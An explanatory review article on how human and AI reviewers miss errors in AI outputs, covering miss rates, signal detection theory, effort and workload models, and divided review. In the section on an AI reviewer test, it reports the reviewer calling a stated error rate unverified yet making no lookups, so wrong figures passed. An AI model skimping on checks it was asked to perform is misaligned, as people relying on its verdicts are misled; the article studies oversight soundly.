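# Missed errors in human review of AI outputs: how they arise, how they are measured and what reduces them

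## What a missed error is and how it is counted

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Organisations review labels for training data, grades, predictions, medical and legal text, computer code and the actions of software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). A missed error is a wrong output that the reviewer marks as correct. The problem is older than AI. In the 1960s, statistical offices were already studying how many wrong codes got past their checkers, and psychologists have long studied why people who search X-rays or luggage overlook the rare thing they are looking for.

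### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a simple review task. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The worker had to find the right row and year in the table, compare the values, and mark the figure correct or incorrect. One screen gave 533 as a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020, meaning indirect emissions from sources such as commuting and business travel, and this matched the table. On other screens, the researchers had planted a figure from the wrong year or row, one with muddled digits, or one that broke the rules printed at the bottom of the screen.

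A verdict like this can turn out in four ways. If the figure is wrong, the worker either catches the error or misses it. If the figure is right, the worker either accepts it or raises a false alarm. A wrong output is what the reviewer is testing for, much as a medical test looks for disease, so a flag counts as a positive result and a missed error is a false negative. Take an invented batch of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

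| | Output is wrong | Output is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 30 (error caught) | 38 (false alarm) | 68 |
| Reviewer accepts it | 20 (missed error) | 912 (correct output accepted) | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Error prevalence is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, which is 5% in this batch. The miss rate, which is useful for judging the reviewer, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as correct, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The residual error rate, which matters to anyone about to use the accepted outputs, is the share of those outputs that are wrong, here 20 of 932, or about 2.1%.

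A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate (38 of 950, or 4%), because a reviewer could miss nothing by flagging every output. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use psychologists' standard distinction between two factors behind these rates, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell what they are looking for from everything else. The criterion is their threshold for reporting it, which in review means how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer flags it. Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other, without changing sensitivity.

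Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, is (30 + 912)/1,000, or 94.2%. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 outputs unread would score 95.0% and miss every error. Because most outputs are correct, overall accuracy mostly measures how the reviewer handled correct outputs, and this problem grows as errors become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000. If cancer were that rare among the scans being read, calling every scan clear would be about 99.9% accurate.

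Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which few people would accept if they had to bear the consequences of both. In an experiment where an AI model reviewed financial briefs, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assigned a loss of 3 minutes to looking up one figure and 10 hours to an error that escaped the check, a ratio of 1 to 200.

The residual error rate has a trap of its own, because it depends on the AI system as much as on the reviewer. With error prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, it equals

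*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

For the reviewer in the batch of 1,000, with *m* at 40% and *f* at 4%, the residual error rate is 0.2% if one output in 200 is wrong and 9.4% if one in five is. A low residual error rate may therefore come from a good system and a poor reviewer. At a prevalence of 1%, for example, if a reviewer has the same false alarm rate but misses 80% of the errors, 99% of the outputs that pass review are still right.

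Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, drew a practical lesson from similar arithmetic. Coding in this sense means sorting written answers, such as job descriptions, into numbered categories. Suppose one group of clerks codes with a 20% error rate and another with 10%, and that checkers from either group find half the errors. The usual arrangement makes the better clerks the checkers, and 10% of the codes end up wrong. Swap the groups and the figure is 5%. (Lyberg divides by all items after correction. In the batch of 1,000 that would give 20 in 1,000, provided the reviewer repaired every error caught, and flagging an error is no guarantee of repairing it.)

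Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors. Elsewhere, "wrong" needs a working definition. Lyberg found that experts differ considerably, and suggested treating the code chosen by a majority of three or more experts as the correct one. In a working review system, the lower left cell of the table is blank, so analysts have to estimate it.

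### Other names for the same event

The literature has no agreed term for a missed error, and some of the terms in use conflict. The most confusing is "false positive". In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models check answers to questions about medical images, and they treated "correct" as the positive class. A false positive, or false acceptance, is then a wrong answer that the checker accepts, so their false positive rate is the miss rate. In face recognition, a false positive is an error by the algorithm, which matches photographs of two different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports the share of these errors that people detected, so the miss rate is the remaining share.

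*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, keeps "false positive" for false alarms but calculates the rate by dividing false flags by all flags. In the batch of 1,000, this gives a rate of 56% (38 of 68) instead of 4%. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

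Other terms are easier to translate. Beck and colleagues call a missed error "undercorrection" and a false alarm "overcorrection", and they compute both rates by column, as in the table. *Counting the Bandages* calls a missed error an "escaped error", and visual search researchers call it a "miss".

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, divide the mistakes people make when using an automated aid into two kinds. An error of commission is following the aid when it is wrong, such as accepting a wrong label that an AI suggested. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no warning, such as overlooking a bug because an automated checker didn't flag it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, can lead to both. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, uses the same terms for errors in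 the document instead of errors by the reader. It classes an invented citation as an error of commission and a missing controlling precedent as an error of omission.

### What the reviewer is asked to judge

A reviewer checking labels sees a suggested category or value, which annotators call a pre-annotation, and accepts or rejects it. If they reject it, they may enter a better one. A reviewer marking an AI's answer to an exam question grades it, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria. A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program, usually alongside automated test results, and approves it or asks for changes.

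A person reviewing an agent gives a different kind of verdict, approving or refusing an action before it happens, such as a command that deletes files. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This approval rate is not a miss rate, because flawless reviewers would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

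When outputs are long, it is unclear what to count as one output. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The error prevalence is 1% if we count statements and 18% if we count answers. A reviewer who catches one false statement but overlooks another in the same answer has missed an error if we count statements, but not if we count answers.

Missed errors also vary in severity, even for simple labels, but a plain miss rate counts them all equally. Lyberg gives the example of a six-digit industry code, where a wrong last digit doesn't affect statistics published at the five-digit level, while a wrong first digit puts a manufacturer in the mining category.

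### Checking with and without the first answer in view

Lyberg distinguishes two basic ways of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first answer and decides whether it is right. Examples are accepting a suggested label, marking an answer, and approving a code change or an agent's action. In independent verification, one or more other people redo the task without seeing the first answer, and a rule, such as a majority vote, settles the result.

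Dependent verification takes little work, but seeing the first answer biases the checker towards accepting it. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers left about half of the wrong codes unchanged.

The US National Center for Health Statistics switched to independent verification of its cause-of-death coding for the 1970 data. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes the procedure. One coder worked through a lot of 2,000 to 4,000 death certificates. Two others then independently coded a 10% sample of it, and a computer matched the three sets of codes. When two coders had entered the same code in the same place, that code became the preferred one, and the system counted an error against the remaining coder if her code differed. If the first coder's error rate was above 5%, a fourth coder recoded the entire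 lot.

One drawback is the extra work, since additional coders must fully code every item in the sample. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 both partly reduced this work by calling in the third coder only when the first two disagreed. Another drawback is the assumption that each item has one right answer. Harris and French point out that vague instructions sometimes allowed two acceptable codes, and a coder who chose one could still be blamed for an error because both colleagues had chosen the other.

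Some flaws may be impossible to find without redoing the work. *From Process to Evidence* observes that nothing in a legal draft leads the reader to a precedent it omits, so the reviewer can find the omission only by doing the research again.

Hiding the first answer does not make errors in the second independent of errors in the first. When Jin and colleagues had models solve a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. People who work from the same manual can also make the same mistakes. Lyberg cites an evaluation in which only about 24% of the wrong industry codes were entirely the coder's fault, and most of the errors came from the coding scheme or the aids for applying it.

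### Why a miss persists

False alarms tend to get discovered, because somebody usually looks at a flagged output again. An accepted output leaves the queue, and if it was wrong, nothing in the process brings it back for another look. The reviewer goes on believing the verdict was right.

Learning algorithms can suffer from the same one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) gives the example of a bank that finds out whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. If its model wrongly rejects good borrowers, the bank has no repayment records to reveal the mistake, so the model may never correct itself, however much other data comes in. A reviewer is in the same position if colleagues follow up only on the outputs the reviewer flagged.

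Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that baggage screeners and radiologists cannot know when or how often they miss a target. The people who checked death certificates before the study by Harris and French had even less information about their misses, and they knew that almost nobody would review their work.

Telling reviewers about their mistakes may not reduce missed errors. Caruso and colleagues describe a comparison of two similar sets of laboratory experiments on rare targets, in which people who were told after each trial whether they had been right missed more targets than people who were not told. One explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target after many confirmations that there was nothing to find. Because the comparison is across studies, other differences between them may have contributed.

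While an accepted error goes unnoticed, other people build on it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed invented court decisions without noticing they were invented. The trial court missed this too and relied on them in an order, which an appeal court later vacated. In data work, a wrong label that a reviewer accepts may become a training example, and Beck and colleagues warn that the next model then learns the mistake.

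People may also use the label as a reference answer for scoring models. If the reviewer missed a model's mistake, any model that repeats the mistake gets credit for it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models scored significantly better against labels people made by reviewing a model's suggestions than against labels people made unaided. The labelling task was subjective, so some of the gap may come from suggestions shifting reviewers' opinions rather than from missed errors.

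When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gets the question right can be marked wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a test of whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce the reference labels, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Scoring newer models against these labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. A model trained on recomputed labels also scored 13.5 points higher on physician-labelled cases than one trained on the original labels.

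Similar faults have turned up in other fields. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 152 cases from three physics benchmarks, which traced 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers added many more tests to a standard set of programming problems and found wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

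Expert reviewers can also miss errors in the reference answers. People, not AI systems, wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and expert mathematicians checked each one. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

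## Models of a single reviewer under rare errors and heavy load

A reviewer can miss an error by looking at it and judging it acceptable, or by stopping before reaching it. Signal detection theory describes the judgement, and models of search and effort describe the decision to stop. In both, a reviewer who makes sensible choices misses a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so a high miss rate does not prove that the reviewer was careless.

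### Judging an output

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers have since used it to study radar operators and medical diagnosis, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses it to study people who decide whether posts break a platform's rules.

In the theory, every output a reviewer reads produces some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but a correct figure can look odd and a wrong one plausible. The suspicion levels of the two groups form overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong outputs centred higher. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "dee-prime"). The criterion is a point on the same scale, and the reviewer flags outputs above it and accepts those below it. The miss rate is therefore the share of the area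 under the wrong-output curve that lies below the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the area under the correct-output curve that lies above it.

To estimate *d′* from a reviewer's record, take

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The reviewer in the batch of 1,000 outputs caught 60% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 4%, which gives 0.25 + 1.75, or 2.0. The formula breaks down if a reviewer catches every error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. This happens often in short tests with few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding half an error to the number caught and one to the total.

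The best place for the criterion depends on what mistakes cost. Let a miss cost *C*<sub>miss</sub> and a false alarm *C*<sub>FA</sub>, and let *p* be the error prevalence. At each level of suspicion, the reviewer should flag an output if accepting it has the higher expected cost. The two costs are equal where the wrong-output curve is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*pC*<sub>miss</sub>) times as high as the correct-output curve. For bell curves of equal width, that point is

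*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) ln[(1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*pC*<sub>miss</sub>)],

measured from the centre of the correct-output curve. The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second moves the criterion up when errors are rare and down when misses are expensive. With *d′* = 2, the best criterion gives these rates:

| Error prevalence | Equal costs: miss rate | Equal costs: false alarm rate | Miss costs 10 times as much: miss rate | Miss costs 10 times as much: false alarm rate |
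|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 2% | 56% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 42% | 4% |

The reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is the same in every row. When 2% of outputs are wrong and misses and false alarms count equally, the best possible reviewer with this ability makes about 18 wrong verdicts per 1,000 outputs. Accepting everything unread would produce 20, so review reduces the total by only about 2.

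Penalizing misses more heavily moves the criterion back down. At a prevalence of 2%, a miss would have to be penalized 49 times as heavily as a false alarm to return the miss rate to 16%. About nine in ten flags would then be false alarms, which someone would have to deal with.

The same formula can also work backwards, from a reviewer's record to the relative harm of misses and false alarms that would justify it. The reviewer in the batch of 1,000 behaved as though a miss did about four times as much harm as a false alarm. *Fairness On The Ground* uses the theory in a similar way, to infer the threshold that labellers apply, but warns that the estimate will be wrong if suspicion does not follow two bell curves. That could easily happen in AI review, where some errors are glaring and others look exactly like correct work.

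Laboratory results broadly support the theory's account of rarity. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarer targets came with a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when these made up 10% of the images. This is close to the 54% in the table, but the match may be luck because the students' sensitivity may not have been 2.

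However, people do not seem to move their criterion as far as the formula recommends. *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998) reports an experiment in which ten people accepted or rejected computer-generated chips under various defect rates and payoffs. Of the five models tested, the one that fit best included a correction for "sluggish beta", the tendency to adjust the criterion in the right direction but too little. At a prevalence of 2%, with misses and false alarms equally serious, a reviewer who made only half the recommended shift would miss 49% of errors instead of 83%. But when misses become more serious, sluggishness works against the organisation because the reviewer doesn't become suspicious enough.

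### Deciding when to stop looking

The models so far assume that the reviewer takes in the whole output before judging it. In a long report or a large code change, the reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes this as weighing the time saved by stopping against the risk of missing the target. The choice depends largely on how likely people think it is that a target is present.

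*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes Chun and Wolfe's model of how people decide when to stop searching, the most thorough model of this decision. A first glance ranks everything in view by its resemblance to the target. The searcher then inspects items one at a time from the top of the ranking and stops when the remaining ones look too unlike the target. Searchers stop a little sooner after each correct report that nothing is there, and search for longer after learning that they missed a target. People who rarely find a target therefore stop sooner and miss a larger share of the targets.

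A reviewer of AI-written reports might likewise start with the most doubtful claims and stop once the rest look safe. After 50 clean reports, they would check fewer claims before stopping. They also seldom learn of a miss, so they would have little reason to search longer. Feedback might not help, though, since the people who got it in the comparison described earlier missed rare targets more often. People also inspect fewer items before giving up if they usually find targets quickly, so a reviewer used to obvious errors may stop too soon to find a subtle one.

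Early stopping cannot explain every miss of a rare target. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, asked ten students to inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans. When they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected their stopping time.

*No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T among the Ls on the faces. A T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. The 10% group missed a larger share of the Ts, yet on trials without a T they searched for just as long as the other group and uncovered about as much, roughly 95% of what there was to see. In more than 90% of misses, the T was in view or the participant had already uncovered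 it. The researchers suggest two causes, a shift in criterion and the difficulty of inspecting objects while handling them. A reviewer who opens and scrolls through source files also has to inspect them while handling them, and could open every file and still overlook the error.

A person monitoring a continuous stream of an agent's actions has no single search to end. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of monitoring with moving displays in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. They attribute the misses to how much an item must look like a target before the viewer inspects it.

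### How much checking is worth its cost

*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives a working speed for factory inspectors that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. The same reasoning applies to a person reviewing AI outputs.

Suppose that an error the reviewer has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in any minute of checking. Then *t* minutes of checking catch a share 1 − exp(−*kt*) of the errors, where *k* measures how fast the reviewer finds them. With *k* = 0.5, the first minute catches 39% of the errors, the second catches 39% of those that remain, and so on. If a minute of checking costs *c* and an escaped error causes a loss *L*, the expected cost per output is

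*ct* + *pL* exp(−*kt*).

Checking should continue until another moment costs as much as it saves, which happens at

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpL*/*c*).

If *kpL* is less than *c*, even the first moment costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero. With *k* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, so that an escaped error costs as much as 100 minutes of checking, the results are:

| Error prevalence | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped errors as a share of all outputs |
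|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 minutes | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.8 minutes | 40% | 2% |
| 2% | none | 100% | 2% |
| 1% | none | 100% | 1% |

The last column stays at 2% until checking stops because the miss rate is *c*/(*kpL*), and multiplying it by the prevalence *p* leaves *c*/(*kL*). Replacing an AI system that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time therefore saves almost three minutes per output, but just as many errors get through. The reviewer's miss rate quadruples, even though they make the best choice in both cases. A better system reduces the number of errors that get through only if the prevalence falls below 2%.

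Above that threshold, an organisation can reduce escaped errors by making checking faster or cheaper, or by raising the reviewer's stake in finding them. If links to the source passages doubled *k*, escaped errors would fall to 1%. Keeping the miss rate at 10% while prevalence drops from 20% to 2% would require a tenfold increase in *L*. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a similar result from Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

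The organisation and the reviewer may not face the same *L*. If the reviewer bears only a quarter of the loss, checking is worthwhile for them only when prevalence is above 8%, instead of 2%, so they will not check a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest between worker and employer. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and check nothing. In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker, and 26 units more to the employer. The worker loses 1.4 units on average by handing a task over unchecked, so anyone who would spend more than 1.4 units of effort doing it by hand prefers to hand it over. The employer loses 2.6 units on average and,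 at every level of effort in the example, would rather have the work done by hand.

A better AI can make the outcome worse. In this example, a worker who cannot check the AI's work and needs 1.2 units of effort to do the task by hand will do it by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker hands the task over, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues show that the switch is abrupt because the worker does best by handing over either everything or nothing, so a small change in ability can move the worker from one to the other.

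These conclusions depend on several assumptions. In the effort model, the reviewer knows the error prevalence and the loss, each output contains at most one error, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer would eventually find any error. Reviewers must also be willing to optimise. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) tested ten people on a task that combined searching with judging. They partly adjusted to probabilities and costs, but often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan or accepting every possible defect they found.

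Whether a better AI system leaves the quality of accepted work unchanged or lowers it depends on how reviewers search. The effort model assumes random search, which has diminishing returns because the reviewer may go over the same ground twice. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* replaces random search with systematic search. A reviewer who covers each part of an output exactly once, recognises any error on sight and needs six minutes for the whole would catch half the errors in half the time, so the best policy is to check either everything or nothing. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, a full check is worthwhile only if the prevalence is above 6%. Improving the AI system from 20% wrong to 5% wrong would then raise escaped errors from none to 5% of all outputs, because the reviewer would stop checking.

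### What a heavier load does

At 4.6 minutes each, 100 outputs take 7.7 hours to review, about a working day. If the AI system starts to produce 200 outputs a day and nobody hires another reviewer, each output gets half the time. The miss rate then rises from exp(−*kt*) = 0.10 to exp(−*kt*/2), which is the square root of 0.10, or 32%. At 400 outputs a day, it is the fourth root, or 56%.

The number of escaped errors rises much faster than the load, because there are more errors to find and the reviewer misses a larger share of them. At a prevalence of 20%, the reviewer misses 2 errors a day with 100 outputs, about 13 with 200 and 45 with 400. To keep the number at 2, the prevalence would have to fall to about 3% with 200 outputs and 0.9% with 400. This calculation leaves out fatigue and assumes that the reviewer divides the time evenly, which is the best policy for similar outputs when returns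 diminish. A systematic searcher with just enough time to cover 100 outputs completely would miss no errors with 100 outputs, 50% with 200 and 75% with 400.

*Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency whose applications triple because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. If the agency's total reviewing time is fixed and its reviewers start with a miss rate of 10%, tripling the load raises that rate to 46%. Halving the 46% through better screening still leaves about seven times as many harmful approvals as before. Accepted outputs also create work because somebody has to act on them, and greater accuracy does not reduce that work.

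### A test on an AI reviewer

*Counting the Bandages*, from October 2026, works out the effort model in minutes and adds the time needed to repair an error. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped error wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and above that level errors escape at a constant 0.85%.

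The paper makes four predictions. Checking time should fall by the same amount each time the AI's error rate drops tenfold, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Escaped errors should not become rarer as the AI improves within that range. Outputs that are easier to verify should lead to fewer escapes. People who overestimate the AI should work faster and let more errors through. In the example, someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted. Someone who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes.

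The prediction about overestimating the AI is the most robust, because it holds for any detection curve. The prediction of a constant escape rate is less robust. For example, if the reviewer stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are, so it rises slightly as the AI system improves.

The paper tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by another AI model. A brief contained nine figures, and the experimenter had planted an error in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. It caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors with 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups respectively. The exponential curve fitted these results better than a straight line, but the fit was rough. The fitted curve gives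 about 28%, 62% and 95% for 1, 3 and 9 lookups.

When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. It switched from none to all nine near the point where its instructions made a full check worthwhile. This looks more like the all-or-nothing rule for systematic search than the gradual adjustment in the effort model. At low error rates, a single lookup would have been slightly better than either extreme. At a prevalence of 10% or more, the reviewer checked every line and no errors escaped, so the experiment could not properly test whether escapes stay constant.

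As predicted, the reviewer missed errors when it overestimated the drafting model's accuracy. When 30% of briefs were wrong but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. Warning the reviewer that the 3% rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

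This test involved one AI model with the costs written into its instructions. A person may not know those costs, may not do the arithmetic and may get tired, so the test is not direct evidence about people.

### Effort and competence

More time helps a reviewer who hasn't looked hard enough, but it does much less for one who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error or the evidence that would expose it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, ability multiplies effort, so a reviewer with half the ability can catch as many errors by putting in twice the effort. This treats a lack of knowledge as slowness, which suits a reviewer who reads tables slowly but not one who has never heard of the drug interaction that makes a medical answer dangerous.

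To allow for such cases, suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to the reviewer however long they look. With a prevalence of 20% and the other values as before, 4.6 minutes of checking would leave a miss rate of 37%, and doubling the time would reduce it only to 31%. The reviewer should then check for slightly less time, 3.9 minutes, because checking can find fewer of the errors. Escaped errors would make up 8% of all outputs: 2% that the reviewer could have found and 6% that they could not.

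Invisible errors also affect how much a better AI system helps. If the prevalence falls to 5% and 30% of errors are still invisible, escapes fall from 8% to 3.5%, because the AI system makes fewer of the errors that only it could have avoided. The benefit will be smaller if its remaining errors are mostly subtle.

A reviewer's verdicts alone may not show which kind of miss is happening. A low *d′* can result from skipped work as well as from a lack of competence. If a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, who catches 84% of errors with a 16% false alarm rate, accepts half the outputs unread, both rates halve and the *d′* calculated from the whole record is about 1.2.

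Knowing what the reviewer looked at helps explain why an error was missed. In *Counting the Bandages*, lookup records showed that all 16 escaped errors in the three arms of the overestimation test came from reviews that never opened a line exposing the mistake. All 20 reviews that did open one corrected the figure, so the misses came entirely from a lack of effort. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people who missed the target had usually exposed it but still failed to report it, though they knew what a T looks like. If a reviewer missed the absence of a precedent from a legal draft, even a record of careful reading would do little to explain why, because the evidence was never on the page.

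Effort and competence may also affect each other over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models checking skill as something an organisation must maintain through practice and investment. When automatic checks improve, extra human skill adds less, so the organisation invests less in it. In the paper's numerical example, a stronger automatic checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. If that checker breaks down after long use, people initially catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation that had relied on a weaker checker.

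## Models of divided review and second reviewers

When there is too much work for one reviewer, an organisation can have several people each read everything, or it can give each person a part, which is called task partitioning. Suppose four people review a long AI-written report, and each would miss half the errors if they read all of it. If all four read everything and miss errors independently, the share of errors that all four miss is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%.

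Now suppose each person takes a quarter of the report and spends the same number of hours on it. Every page gets four times as much of that person's time. In the effort model, this works as well as four separate readings, so 6.25% of errors escape again. (If each person spent only a quarter of the hours, half the errors would escape, as with a single reviewer, but the review would finish four times sooner.)

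The tie depends on every reviewer being able to find every error. The table shows the share of errors missed when some reviewers cannot find some errors.

| | Everyone reads everything | Each reads a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can find any error | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 20% of errors are visible only by comparing two parts | 6.25% | 25% |
| Each reviewer has their own blind spot, covering a random 20% of errors | 6.25% | 22% |
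| All reviewers share one blind spot, covering the same 20% of errors | 22% | 22% |

The 25% consists of the 20% of errors that nobody can see plus 6.25% of the rest. In the rows with blind spots, a reviewer still misses half of all errors in one full reading, which means missing 37.5% of the errors they are able to see. Effort equal to four full readings leaves 2% of those visible errors, plus the 20% of all errors that fall in the blind spot. Dividing the report creates two problems: nobody compares the parts, and nobody else checks for the errors a reviewer is unable to see. Having every reviewer read the whole report avoids the second problem only if their blind spots differ. These models are illustrative, and their rates are invented rather than measured from real reviewers.

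### Errors that fall between the parts

A cross-part error can be found only by comparing two separately reviewed parts. Suppose the summary of an AI-written annual report gives revenue growth as 12%, while a table thirty pages later gives 8%. The person reviewing the summary sees nothing odd about 12%. The person reviewing the table checks the 8% against the accounts, finds that it matches and accepts it. Both miss the contradiction despite reading their own parts carefully. If the first reviewer also had the table, one person could find the error, so it would not be a cross-part error.

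*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) gives an example from software in which two statements in a design assume different directions for measuring an angle. Either statement could be fine alone, but together they produce a program that does not work.

Finer division creates more errors of this kind. If two contradictory statements fall at random places in a document, the chance that they land in different parts is 75% with four equal parts and 90% with ten. The number of pairs of parts to compare rises from 6 to 45. Related statements are usually closer together than random placement would put them, so dividing the document along its natural boundaries helps keep them in the same part.

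A mixed arrangement misses fewer errors than pure division. Suppose three people each review a third of the report while the fourth reads all of it and finds cross-part errors as easily as other errors. Errors within a part still escape at 6.25%, because the total effort on each page is unchanged, but the fourth reader catches half the cross-part errors. The overall miss rate falls from 25% to 15%. If two people read everything and the other two take half each, it falls to 10%.

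By this calculation, nobody should ever divide a document, so the model must leave out the reasons for doing so. Parnas and Weiss give several: in conventional design reviews, people receive more material than they can absorb, much of it is outside their competence, and no part gets a concentrated examination when the whole team is responsible for everything. They split the review of a Navy aircraft's flight software by section and by type of question. In one type of review, reviewers only compared each module's stated assumptions with the description of its functions. A few people also did overall reviews, in case the specialised ones had missed something. Parnas and Weiss say the method found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts.

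The length of a text may be another reason to divide its review. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when several AI readers split a long text. Quality suffers from information lost in the split, mistakes within each part, and mistakes in merging the results. If a single reader's losses grow faster than the length of the text, while the losses per part stay bounded, splitting must give better results beyond some length. In tests on models from 2024, weaker models reading parts often did better than a stronger model reading the whole text. The exception was tasks that depended heavily on connections between parts, where even perfect readers could not recover what the split had lost. These results are for AI readers and don't show whether people's misses also grow faster than length.

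Xu and colleagues illustrate what readers need to pass on when each sees only one part. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each reader has to return the two smallest numbers in their part, not just the second-smallest. Similarly, if reviewers return only "correct" or "incorrect" for their parts, whoever combines the verdicts has nothing to compare. A list of the figures and definitions each part relies on would be more useful.

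Sometimes the division follows expertise, and no one person could judge the whole even with unlimited time. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions on which each specialist can judge only one option. A cardiologist might know that the answer is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. If specialists chosen at random rule out options, and the AI avoided a share *q* of the ruled-out options, its estimated accuracy on questions with *K* options is

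(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* at 95%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Matching the precision of an estimate from full answers would take about 3.4 times as many judgements. The method measures how common errors are without anyone who can confirm that an answer is correct, provided that the specialists are right within their own fields. It is much less useful for stopping a particular wrong answer, because ruling out one option exposes that answer only one time in three.

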